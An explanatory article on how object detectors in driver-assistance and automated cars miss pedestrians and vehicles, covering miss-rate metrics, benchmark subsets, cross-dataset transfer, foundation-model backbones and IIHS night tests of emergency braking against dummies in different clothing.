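# Why object detectors miss pedestrians and vehicles that look unfamiliar or are partly hidden

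## What does an object detector do, and what counts as a miss?

An object detector is a program that tries to find every object of chosen kinds in an image and mark where each one is. It returns a set of rectangular boxes, each with a class (such as person or car) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Manufacturers build detectors into automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver does not react. Developers of automated cars use them to locate the people and vehicles around the car. Modern detectors are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using example images, rather than from rules that an engineer wrote.

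Every object detector misses some people. It may miss people whose clothing differs from that in the training images, and people and vehicles that are in dark areas or partly hidden. The measured miss rate depends on what counts as a miss, which the field defines fairly exactly, and on conventions about which people to count. Two detectors with the same published miss rate may have been tested on very different street scenes.

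### From one street image to a list of boxes

Suppose a camera behind a windscreen takes a picture of a street. A woman is crossing the road, a car approaches from the other side, and a man stands behind a parked van with only his head and shoulders in view.

The detector begins with feature extraction. A convolutional network passes layers of small learned filters over the image and produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers in which each cell describes the visual patterns in one patch of the picture. Cell size matters for distant people. The detector introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) has one cell for every 16 pixels of the resized image, while a typical pedestrian in driving footage may be only 40 pixels wide and span two or three cells. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) halved the step to 8 pixels, and its version of the detector missed fewer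 pedestrians.

Faster R-CNN next proposes candidate boxes. It places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every cell of the grid, in three sizes and three shapes. A 1,000 by 600 pixel picture gives about 60 by 40 cells and therefore roughly 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for "object" against "background" and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit any object under it. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000 candidates, and Ren and colleagues found that the best 300 were enough at test time.

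Each remaining candidate then receives a score for every class on the training list and one for background. In the invented street, the woman's box might score 0.96 for "person", the car's 0.91 for "car" and the man's 0.41 for "person". The detector discards candidates that score below a confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the man is missing from the output, although the network did place a box on him.

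Several boxes usually remain around the same object, a few pixels apart. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next-highest remaining box until it has processed them all. Because overlap is the only test for a duplicate, NMS also deletes correct boxes around people who stand close together in a crowd.

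Detectors fall into two families. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN or its successor Cascade R-CNN, first proposes regions of the image that are likely to hold an object, then classifies and refines each region. A one-stage detector, such as YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet, FCOS or CSP, predicts classes and boxes in one pass, without a separate proposal step.

The original YOLO, from *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), outputs only 98 boxes per image. It scores each box by multiplying the probability of the class by an estimate of how well the box fits the object, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that somebody is there. Faster R-CNN also dates from 2015, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still presents it as a leading choice for high-accuracy work, including autonomous driving.

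### The labelled images

Training and testing both require pictures in which people have marked the right answers. Annotators usually draw a full box around the whole body or vehicle, estimating where the hidden parts lie. In some datasets they also draw a visible box around the part in view. Visibility is the area of the visible box divided by the area of the full box. For the man behind the van, it might be 0.4. The van is the occluder, the object that hides the rest of him.

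Much of the research on missed pedestrians and vehicles draws on five datasets:

- Caltech, which Dollár, Wojek and colleagues document in *Pedestrian Detection*, consists of about ten hours of video from a car in greater Los Angeles, with 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 different pedestrians.
- KITTI, a set of street images from a single city, labels cars as well as people and has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images, according to its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*.
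- CityPersons adds full and visible boxes for about 35,000 people to 5,000 images from 27 cities, most of them German.
- CrowdHuman, from Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdHuman*, collects web photographs with an average of 22.6 people in each, against roughly seven in CityPersons and about one in Caltech.
- EuroCity Persons, from Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2019), in *EuroCity Persons*, covers 31 cities in 12 European countries, by day and by night and in all four seasons, with over 238,200 labelled people.

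Researchers train on one part of a dataset and count misses on another part that the training procedure never used.

### When a box counts as a match

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the annotator's, so the count needs a rule for "close enough". The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined area:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

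If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far left shares 3,000 square pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. At 14 pixels too far left, the IoU falls to 0.48. The usual threshold is 0.5, so only the 10-pixel error passes. Dollár and colleagues tested other thresholds on Caltech and found that results barely changed below about 0.6, but every detector's miss rate rose quickly above that. For KITTI, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* sets the threshold at 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

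Matching starts with the most confident predicted box and continues in descending order of confidence. Each true box can match at most one predicted box. A matched prediction is a true positive. An unmatched prediction is a false positive, or false alarm, including a second box on a person the detector has already found. A miss is a labelled person or vehicle whose true box does not overlap enough with any predicted box above the confidence threshold.

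The Caltech protocol compares each detection with the person's full box, even when part of the person is hidden. A box that perfectly fits the visible head and shoulders of the man behind the van lies wholly inside his full box, so its IoU with the full box equals his visibility, 0.4. The benchmark records both a miss and a false alarm. To match anyone less than half visible, a detector has to extend the box over hidden parts of the body. In some recorded misses, therefore, the detector found the person but misjudged their extent, and a braking system might well be able to use such a box.

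Two ratios summarise the count over a whole test set:

miss rate = misses / (misses + true positives)

false positives per image = false positives / number of images

### The threshold, and one number for the whole curve

Neither ratio means much without the other. A detector with its threshold at zero reports nearly everything, so it misses very few people but raises a great many false alarms. A detector that reports nothing avoids false alarms entirely but misses everyone.

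In a hypothetical test set of 100 images with 100 labelled pedestrians, a detector with a threshold of 0.9 might find 70 of them and raise one false alarm, which is a miss rate of 30% at 0.01 false positives per image. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces the misses to 14 but raises the false alarms to 10. At 0.2, the detector misses only 7 pedestrians but raises 100 false alarms, an average of one per image. These differences come entirely from the threshold, since the network and its weights are the same in all three cases.

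To compare detectors by a single figure, Dollár and colleagues read the miss rate at nine false-alarm levels, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and average the results. The usual form of this log-average miss rate is the geometric mean:

MR^-2 = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln MR(f_i) ), for i = 1 to 9

Here f_i is a false-alarm level and MR(f_i) the miss rate at that level; the −2 refers to the lowest level, 10^-2. The invented detector might give these values:

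| False positives per image | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 30% |
| 0.018 | 25% |
| 0.032 | 21% |
| 0.056 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.18 | 12% |
| 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.56 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 7% |

The natural logarithms of the nine miss rates (0.30, 0.25 and so on) add up to about −17.50. Dividing by nine gives −1.944, and exp(−1.944) is 0.143, so MR^-2 is about 14.3%. The ordinary average would be 16%. The geometric mean responds to proportional change, so cutting the miss rate at the 0.56 level from 8% to 4% lowers the score exactly as much as cutting the first miss rate from 30% to 15%. It is also usually close to the miss rate at 0.1 false positives per image, which is 14% here, because miss-rate curves are close to straight lines on logarithmic axes.

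MR^-2 averages the miss rate over nine thresholds, while a car runs at one, so we can't conclude that a car with this detector would miss one pedestrian in seven. The false-alarm levels in the average are also far too high for automatic braking. Caltech's camera records 30 frames a second, so 0.01 false positives per image means a false detection about every three seconds, and the loosest level means 30 every second. Braun and colleagues say that finding about 90% of people is acceptable for driver assistance in practice, provided that the false-alarm rate is practically zero. To meet the false-alarm requirement on single images, a detector would need a stricter threshold than any used for the table, and its miss rate would be above 30%. Complete systems partly avoid this problem because they can combine successive frames and use motion or depth to restrict the search.

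The benchmark scores each frame separately, but a pedestrian in the Caltech video stays in view for about five seconds on average. The standard test uses one frame per second, so the detector gets about five chances to find that person. Misses in different frames are not independent. If they were, a detector with a 14% miss rate would miss only about one pedestrian in 19,000 in all five frames. But a pedestrian's coat stays the same from one frame to the next, and a shadow or parked van often does too, so the detector can keep missing the person for as long as the cause lasts. MR^-2 does not distinguish scattered misses, which a tracking system can bridge, from a run of misses on one person, which is far more dangerous.

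The score does allow a comparison between detectors tested under the same rules, on the same images and the same selection of people.

### Whom the standard test leaves out

That selection has a large effect. Researchers usually report scores for subsets of the labelled pedestrians, defined by height in pixels and by visibility, and rarely for all of them. The definitions below are from *Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022), which is later than the Caltech study with the same main title.

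| Subset | Height in pixels | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | at least 50 | at least 0.65 |
| Small | 50 to 75 | at least 0.65 |
| Heavy | at least 50 | 0.2 to 0.65 |

People outside the chosen subset stay in the images as "ignore" regions, and finding or missing them does not affect the detector's score.

When a publication gives a single miss rate, it is nearly always the one for Reasonable. Dollár and colleagues introduced this subset because detectors at the time did so badly on small and heavily hidden people that a score over all pedestrians was little help in comparing detectors. The best of the sixteen detectors they tested had a log-average miss rate of 83% on all labelled pedestrians and 51% on Reasonable. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but a gap between easy and hard cases remains. Hasan and colleagues report that Cascade R-CNN has a miss rate on Caltech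 of 6.2% for Reasonable and 55.3% for Heavy.

The height limit alone removes about half of Caltech's labelled pedestrians, whose median height is 48 pixels. Pixel height also depends on distance. With the Caltech camera, a person 1.8 metres tall measures 50 pixels at about 36 metres, which a car at 55 km/h covers in 2.4 seconds. Reasonable excludes everyone farther away, including people 30 to 50 pixels tall, who are two and a half to four seconds ahead. Dollár and colleagues argued that a safety system most needs to find people between 30 and 80 pixels tall, because once someone appears taller than that, there may be too little time to warn the driver. A higher-resolution camera captures people at 50 pixels from farther away, so the limit is less severe for newer datasets.

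The visibility limit also excludes many pedestrians. More than 70% of Caltech's pedestrians are partly hidden in at least one frame. In CityPersons, fewer than 30% are fully visible, and the visibility patterns that roughly correspond to Reasonable cover about 56%, so more than four in ten fall outside it. Heavy includes some of these, but only down to a visibility of 0.2. If only the top of a child's head shows above a car bonnet, the child may be in neither subset. Some papers report an extra CityPersons subset, Heavy*, which includes visibilities down to zero.

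Whether a miss counts also depends on the person's posture and activity. The CityPersons pedestrian test counts people who are walking, running or standing, but treats cyclists, people sitting and people in unusual postures as "ignore" regions. EuroCity Persons does the same with anyone sitting, lying or behind glass.

Benchmarks do not always define subsets the same way. In EuroCity Persons, "Reasonable" means taller than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden, and "Small" means 30 to 60 pixels tall. CityPersons defines "Reasonable" differently and uses images of different streets, so Reasonable scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable. KITTI has its own Easy, Moderate and Hard levels and scores detectors by precision and recall, so its results cannot be converted into MR^-2.

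### Three meanings of "new"

A claim that a detector can or cannot handle "new" or "unfamiliar" objects may refer to any of three different problems, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

A new instance is an unseen example of a known class. For a detector that has "person" as a class, a woman in a silver rain cape is a new instance if the training images show thousands of pedestrians but neither her nor her cape. Every sound benchmark score partly measures how well a detector finds new instances, because the people in the test images differ from those in the training images. Braun and colleagues split their recordings into training and test parts only at points where the car was moving faster than 7 km/h, so that a person waiting at a traffic light would not appear in both. However, most new people in the test images look much like those in the training images, so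 a good average score can hide poor results on people who look unusual.

A new category is a class that nobody labelled in training, such as deer for a detector trained on people and vehicles. The detector has no class score for "deer". If deer appeared in the training images, training would have treated them as background and taught the network to give them low scores. An ordinary benchmark doesn't count the undetected deer as a miss either, because it has no true box for it.

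A new domain means images from a different place, camera or condition. For example, a detector trained on dry daytime streets in German cities might be used in Los Angeles, or on a wet night. The classes are the same and the pedestrians may look ordinary, but the contrast, colours and background differ from those in the training images. Researchers study this through cross-dataset evaluation, in which they train a detector on one dataset and test it on another without further training. Hasan and colleagues write training on A and testing on B as A → B, for example CityPersons → Caltech.

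Real cases can combine these, as when the woman in the silver cape crosses an unlit road. Whether something is an unusual instance of one category or belongs to another also depends on the dataset's labeling rules. EuroCity Persons labels a wheelchair user as a rider, with the wheelchair as the vehicle. In CityPersons, the rider class covers only people on bicycles and motorbikes, so the same person would most likely be labeled "sitting", and failing to detect them would not count as a miss in the pedestrian test.

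## How much worse do detectors do outside their training data?

A detector's miss rate on unfamiliar streets may barely change, or it may more than quadruple. The detector's design explains some of that range, but its training images explain more. Much of the evidence on pedestrians comes from *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) and the extended study they published in 2022. Those experiments are now dated, and detectors built on large pretrained models do considerably better on some kinds of unfamiliar images.

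### The same detectors on different streets

In a 2022 study, Hasan and colleagues tested seven detectors on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Five were designed for pedestrians, namely BGCNet, CSP, PRNet, ALFNet and FRCNN, the CityPersons project's version of Faster R-CNN. The other two were general-purpose detectors, Cascade R-CNN and a Faster R-CNN with a newer backbone (the part of the network that extracts features). The team also tested FRCNN without its pedestrian adaptations. The table shows the study's MR^-2 results on the Reasonable subset, in per cent.

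| Detector | Caltech → Caltech | CityPersons → Caltech | CityPersons → CityPersons | Caltech → CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 12.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| PRNet | – | 10.7 | 10.8 | – |
| ALFNet | 6.1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 47.3 |
| FRCNN | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| FRCNN without adaptations | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, newer backbone | 9.7 | 11.8 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
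| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |

BGCNet is the best detector on Caltech when it trains there, with a miss rate of 4.1%. When the detectors train on CityPersons instead, BGCNet's miss rate on Caltech is 10.2%, and Cascade R-CNN, which was two points behind after training on Caltech, takes the lead with 8.8%. The miss rate more than doubles for all four specialists with results for both training sets, while Cascade R-CNN's rises by about two-fifths. Hasan and colleagues call Cascade R-CNN's two scores comparable, which understates the increase. The backbone can't explain the difference between Cascade R-CNN and BGCNet, since both use a convolutional network called HRNet.

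General-purpose detectors don't all share Cascade R-CNN's advantage. Faster R-CNN, the other general-purpose detector in the comparison, scores 11.8% on Caltech after training on CityPersons, which is worse than both BGCNet and PRNet.

Every detector in the table does badly when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Cascade R-CNN is again the best, but its miss rate is 36.5%, compared with 11.2% when it is trained on CityPersons itself.

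### Designs that fit one benchmark

Hasan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that researchers had tailored their detectors to the popular benchmarks. Caltech and CityPersons, for example, give every full box the same proportions. In *WiderPerson*, a dataset with a similar protocol (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019), the annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software adds a box whose width is 0.41 times its height. A detector with that ratio built in needs to predict only the person's height. This helps on Caltech but hurts on datasets where annotators draw boxes to each person's actual width.

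Comparing the two versions of FRCNN is the cleanest test of this explanation, because they share a backbone and differ only in the adaptations, which include anchors sized for the benchmark's pedestrians, rescaled input images and a finer feature grid. When the detector is trained on CityPersons, the adaptations cut its miss rate on CityPersons from 24.1% to 15.4% but raise it on Caltech from 17.6% to 21.1%, as expected if the explanation is right. When it is trained on Caltech, however, they lower the miss rate on both datasets, so tailoring a detector does not always make it transfer worse.

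Hasan and colleagues compared Cascade R-CNN with CSP, a one-stage pedestrian detector, over a wider range of datasets. Their comparison adds two training sets: CrowdHuman, which consists of web photographs, and Wider Pedestrian, which mixes surveillance and street images. Scores are again MR^-2 on the Reasonable subset, in per cent.

| Training → test | Cascade R-CNN | CSP |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons → CityPersons | 11.2 | 9.4 |
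| EuroCity Persons → CityPersons | 10.9 | 11.5 |
| CrowdHuman → CityPersons | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| Wider Pedestrian → CityPersons | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| EuroCity Persons → EuroCity Persons | 6.9 | 19.4 |
| CityPersons → EuroCity Persons | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| CrowdHuman → EuroCity Persons | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Wider Pedestrian → EuroCity Persons | 16.1 | 24.1 |
| CityPersons → Caltech | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| EuroCity Persons → Caltech | 8.1 | 10.4 |
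| CrowdHuman → Caltech | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Wider Pedestrian → Caltech | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Cascade R-CNN does better than CSP in nine of the ten pairings where the training and test datasets differ. In the tenth, where the detectors are trained on CrowdHuman and tested on CityPersons, CSP does better by more than three points.

CSP scores 19.4% on EuroCity Persons even when it trains on that dataset, almost the same as after training on CityPersons, so unfamiliar streets can't be the main problem. A plausible cause is that CSP draws boxes with fixed proportions, which EuroCity Persons does not use. If so, CSP may have found many of the pedestrians but drawn boxes of the wrong width. The two detectors also differ in much besides the number of stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a second stage.

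### Many images of few people

The other explanation is repetitive training data. A research car records street after street from the same camera position, and each person it passes appears in many frames. The number of images is therefore a poor measure of variety, as Hasan and colleagues' counts for the training data show.

| Dataset | Images | Labelled people | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
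| Caltech | 42,782 | 13,674 | 1,273 |
| CityPersons | 2,975 | 19,238 | 19,238 |
| EuroCity Persons (day) | 21,795 | 201,323 | 201,323 |
| CrowdHuman | 15,000 | 339,565 | 339,565 |
| Wider Pedestrian | 90,000 | 287,131 | 287,131 |

Each person in the Caltech training images appears about eleven times on average. CrowdHuman has about a third as many images but more than 260 times as many people, and with them a far wider range of postures, backgrounds and clothing. (The last column assumes that nobody appears twice in the other four datasets, which is likelier for separate web photographs than for street recordings.)

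Researchers can collect such varied images deliberately. Zhang, Xie and colleagues built WiderPerson, a different dataset from Wider Pedestrian, by searching Google, Bing and Baidu with more than 50 keywords, including "marathon", "square dance" and "group photo". They started with about 50,000 pictures, removed duplicates and those with few people, and kept 13,382, which show an average of nearly 29 people each.

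Varied training data can help a detector more than data from the place where it is tested. On Caltech, Cascade R-CNN has a miss rate of 3.4% after training on CrowdHuman and 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. On CityPersons, though, training on the same dataset still works better. Hasan and colleagues report a miss rate of 11.2% for a Cascade R-CNN trained on CityPersons and 12.8% for one trained only on CrowdHuman and Wider Pedestrian together. The 12.8% result used an HRNet backbone. With ResNet-50, an older and smaller convolutional network, the same training data gave 16.0%.

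How similar the datasets are also matters. EuroCity Persons has fewer people than CrowdHuman, but its images look much like those in CityPersons, with a similar camera position, resolution and part of the world. Cascade R-CNN scores 10.9% on CityPersons after training on EuroCity Persons, slightly better than after training on CityPersons itself. But a detector trained on CityPersons does much worse on EuroCity Persons, scoring 17.4% against 6.9% for one trained on EuroCity Persons. The test streets are equally unfamiliar in both cases, but EuroCity Persons is the larger dataset and covers most of what is in CityPersons.

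Hasan and colleagues trained detectors in two steps, first on a broad dataset for variety and then on EuroCity Persons for its resemblance to the test data. With Wider Pedestrian as the first step, Cascade R-CNN reached a miss rate of 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech without training on images from either. The human miss rate on Caltech is about 0.9%. The method also lowered the CityPersons miss rate of MobileNet, a small backbone for devices with limited computing power, from 19.1% with EuroCity Persons alone to 11.4% with Wider Pedestrian as the first step. Broader training data may therefore help a car with modest hardware more than a better detector would.

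### Cars in another country

Vehicle detectors also do worse abroad, but many of the cars counted as missed were found and given a box of the wrong size. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studied detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The team trained them on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and on four datasets from American cities, one of which also includes Singapore. They then tested every detector on every dataset.

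They scored the detectors by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and AP averages it over different levels of recall, the share of labelled objects found. A higher AP is better, unlike with MR^-2. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's American recordings, the detector trained on Waymo data reached an AP of 85.3, while the one trained on KITTI reached 11.9.

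Wang and colleagues then lowered the IoU needed for a match, using KITTI as the test set. Below about 0.4, detectors trained on the other datasets did as well as the one trained on KITTI, so they had found the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes. American cars are larger on average than German ones. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup more than 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, at about 4 metres. A sensor sees a car from only one side, so the detector has to estimate where the far side is based on the cars in its training data.

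Such guesses count as misses under the usual KITTI IoU threshold of 0.7. Suppose a detector puts a 4-metre box on a 5.3-metre pickup, correctly aligned at one end. If the width and height are right, the IoU is 0.75 and the box passes. If the width and height are also each 10% too small, the IoU falls to 0.61 and the pickup counts as missed.

Wang and colleagues resized the cars in the KITTI training data by the difference in average car dimensions between the two places, changing both the labelled boxes and the laser points inside them. After further training on the altered scenes, the KITTI detector's AP on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 53.3. Ten labelled Waymo scenes raised it to 70.9. Adding the size difference to the detector's output boxes raised AP only from 11.9 to 16.2, partly because the detector had already enlarged them somewhat in response to the larger cars.

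All these remedies require some knowledge of the place where the detector will be used. *DRAFE* (2026), on detecting traffic objects across cities, distinguishes such adaptation from generalization, where a detector must work in places that supplied no data. The size problem may be milder for camera detectors that draw two-dimensional boxes, because the car's outline is visible in the image. The study tested detectors only on ordinary cars, so it did not measure how well they find unusual vehicles.

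### Transformers and large pretrained models

Unlike convolutional networks, transformers compare patches of the image with one another and learn which ones to draw information from. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues replaced HRNet, the convolutional network in their Cascade R-CNN detector, with a transformer called Swin. They concluded that convolutional networks transferred better to other datasets.

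Hasan and colleagues' results were mixed. Swin, a transformer, had the lower miss rate when both datasets came from European streets. For instance, when trained on CityPersons and tested on EuroCity Persons, it had a miss rate of 14.8%, against 17.4% for HRNet. HRNet did better in five of six tests after training on CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian. The largest gaps were on Caltech, where Swin's miss rate was 10.1% after training on CrowdHuman and HRNet's was 3.4%. But Swin was also behind after training on Caltech, so Caltech's small, low-resolution pedestrians may account for part of its difficulty. Hasan and colleagues suggested that transformers were new and that researchers had not yet learned to tune them as well as older networks.

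Since then, the more important change has been in pretraining. A vision foundation model is a large network that learns general visual features from a very large image collection before any training in object detection. *GIFT* (2026) adapts one of these, the transformer DINOv2, as a detector's backbone. *VFM4SDG* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps a ResNet-50 backbone and uses a related model, DINOv3, to guide the rest of the detector. Its detector belongs to the DETR family, in which each of a limited set of "queries" searches the image features and returns one object or none.

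Both studies use a benchmark in which detectors are trained only on clear daytime driving images, then tested in fog, rain and darkness. The scores are AP averaged over seven classes of road user, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. "Unseen conditions" is the average score over fog, rain at dusk, clear nights and rainy nights.

| Detector | Clear day | Unseen conditions | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, older convolutional backbone | 56.2 | 27.9 | 14.2 |
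| Co-DETR, ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 38.2 | 18.3 |
| Co-DETR with VFM4SDG, ResNet-50 | 71.0 | 45.8 | 29.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with GIFT, DINOv2 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 47.1 |

The older Faster R-CNN keeps half of its clear-day score in unseen conditions, and the version with GIFT keeps about 77%. Pretraining accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate test with artificially degraded street images, a Faster R-CNN on an unmodified DINOv2 backbone scored 44.0 on the clean images, only slightly more than the older version's 42.2. On the degraded images, it scored 29.3 and the older version scored 15.4.

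GIFT then adds a way of training the backbone without undoing what it has learned. Ordinary training on clear-day images can distort the relations between the pretrained features. GIFT therefore transforms the pretrained weights mainly through a series of reflections, each of the form

H = I − 2vvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and v a learned vector of length 1. A reflection changes the direction of the weight vectors but leaves their lengths and the angles between them as they were. A small additional scaling step lets the network emphasise features that are useful for detection. With both, the score on degraded images rises from 29.3 to 43.5.

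These results supersede the practical advice of 2022, since the best detector in the table has a transformer backbone. But they don't establish which architecture itself transfers better, because DINOv2 also differs from the older backbones in size and pretraining, and the VFM4SDG experiments use the same convolutional backbone throughout. A fair test would compare a convolutional network and a transformer with the same pretraining.

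Most of the remaining gap comes from missed objects. Zhang, Han and colleagues applied increasingly strong artificial weather and style changes to 2,000 test images and sorted Co-DETR's errors by type. Misses increased at every step, while confusion between classes, such as mistaking a car for a truck, stayed low, and false alarms mostly stayed low or fell. The detector's response to a car weakened until it treated the car as background.

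Detectors do worse on people than on cars. With VFM4SDG, the AP for people falls from 73.5 on clear days to 49.7 in fog and 22.6 on rainy nights, while the AP for cars falls from 87.4 to 68.5 and 47.6. An average over vehicles can also hide large differences between types. On rainy nights, the AP is 40.8 for trucks but only 6.5 for motorcycles.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar benefit on everyday objects. A 100-million-parameter detector on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone set a new best result on COCO, a standard photo dataset. It had a particularly clear lead on COCO-O, a companion set of images unlike those in training.

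Using text descriptions in training has helped less so far. *CLIP the Gap*, which uses descriptions of weather and lighting to vary the training features, scores 52.5 on clear days and 31.6 in unseen conditions on the same driving benchmark. Open-vocabulary detectors accept any class a user describes in words. *CLIP the Gap* is not one, so its scores are weak evidence of how well they would transfer.

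None of these newer tests evaluates a pedestrian detector in a different country from the one it was trained in, or reports MR^-2, so they can't show how far the gaps that Hasan and colleagues measured have closed. Speed is another obstacle to using such models in cars. The most accurate GIFT detector processes about five images a second on a desktop graphics card, while Caltech's camera records 30.

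## Why can clothing alone make a detector miss a person?

A detector can miss a person in full view on a familiar street because of what the person is wearing. This is a new-instance problem, which a good average benchmark score can hide. The most direct evidence comes from test tracks, where researchers drove cars at dummies in different outfits.

### How an outfit lowers the score

Training adjusts a detector's weights until the boxes labelled "person" get high scores and everything else gets low ones. Any visual pattern that helps separate the two gains influence, even if it is just common among people rather than essential to them. Such patterns include the gap between two legs, the colour of denim, and the dark edge of a coat against pale pavement.

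An invented detector with only three features shows how this can go wrong. Each feature is a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present), and the detector combines them as follows:

score = sigmoid(−3 + 2 × outline + 1.5 × legs + 1.5 × head)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a score between 0 and 1. For a person in ordinary clothes, all three features are 1, the sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. If the same person puts on a patterned rain cape that breaks up the outline and covers most of the legs, the outline feature drops to 0.4 and the legs feature to 0.2, while the head feature stays at 1. The sum is then −3 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.5 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector misses the person even though their face is fully visible.

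Training on ordinary images may not prevent this weakness, because they nearly always show the three features together. A second detector with weights of 1, 1 and 3 instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.5 would also give ordinary pedestrians a score of 0.88, but it would give the person in the cape 0.65 and so detect them. The two detectors would perform equally well in a test on ordinarily dressed people.

Rare features have a further problem. The standard training rule for a score like this one changes each weight in proportion to

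(correct answer − score) × feature

where the correct answer is 1 for a person and 0 for background. If a feature such as the sheen of silver fabric is 0 in almost every training image, its weight hardly moves, and the sheen adds next to nothing to the score when it does appear. The cape takes away familiar evidence and supplies none in its place.

Some clothing may even lower a person's score. Reflective strips are common in street images on posts, barriers and signs, which are all background to a pedestrian detector, so training could give them a negative weight. If the invented detector had a fourth feature for strips, with a weight of −2.5, a road worker wearing them would score 0.38 even with a perfect outline, legs and head.

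Real networks combine thousands of learned features over many layers, and few of those features match anything people have a name for. The example shows how clothing can cause a miss, but not how often it does.

### Texture and shape

Clothing can mislead even a detector that relies on body shape and ignores colour and fabric. A camera records only brightness and colour, so the network has to work out shapes from the places where these change, and clothes determine many of those places. Black trousers on an unlit road produce almost no edge. Reflective strips on the same trousers produce very strong edges that don't follow the outline of a leg, so a person standing normally may appear in the image as a set of separate bars.

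Detectors that rely on shape can also miss people in unusual postures. Ono (2025) argues in *HitoMi-Cam* that convolutional detectors depend on the shapes in their training data, and notes that about 85% of the people in COCO are upright. In a simulated search-and-rescue scene, the best convolutional detector Ono compared had an AP of only 53.8%. That result concerns posture rather than clothing, but a long cape or a large rucksack also changes a person's silhouette.

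### Four outfits on a dark track

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) isolated the effect of clothing by changing a dummy's clothes and keeping everything else the same. They ran the tests with real cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The cars were three small 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) in the dark while an adult dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road, and the car would hit the dummy unless it braked.

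The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- black trousers with a highly reflective running jacket
- black clothes with 3-centimetre strips of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, on the limbs and joints
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

Light towers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20. The table shows the average percentage by which each car, using low-beam headlights, reduced its speed before reaching the dummy. A value of 100 means that the car avoided a collision every time. The figures are from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

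| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
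| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The reflective strips had the clearest effect. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for a dummy wearing them, at any lighting level, even though the CX-5 slowed by 84% at 20 lux for the dummy in the same black clothes without strips. Human drivers, by contrast, quickly recognise a walking person who has strips on the moving joints, an effect known as biological motion.

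With road lighting at 10 lux, the CR-V nearly stopped for white clothes, slowed slightly for black and didn't slow for either reflective outfit. Its results without road lighting can't show a clothing effect, because on low beams it didn't slow for any outfit.

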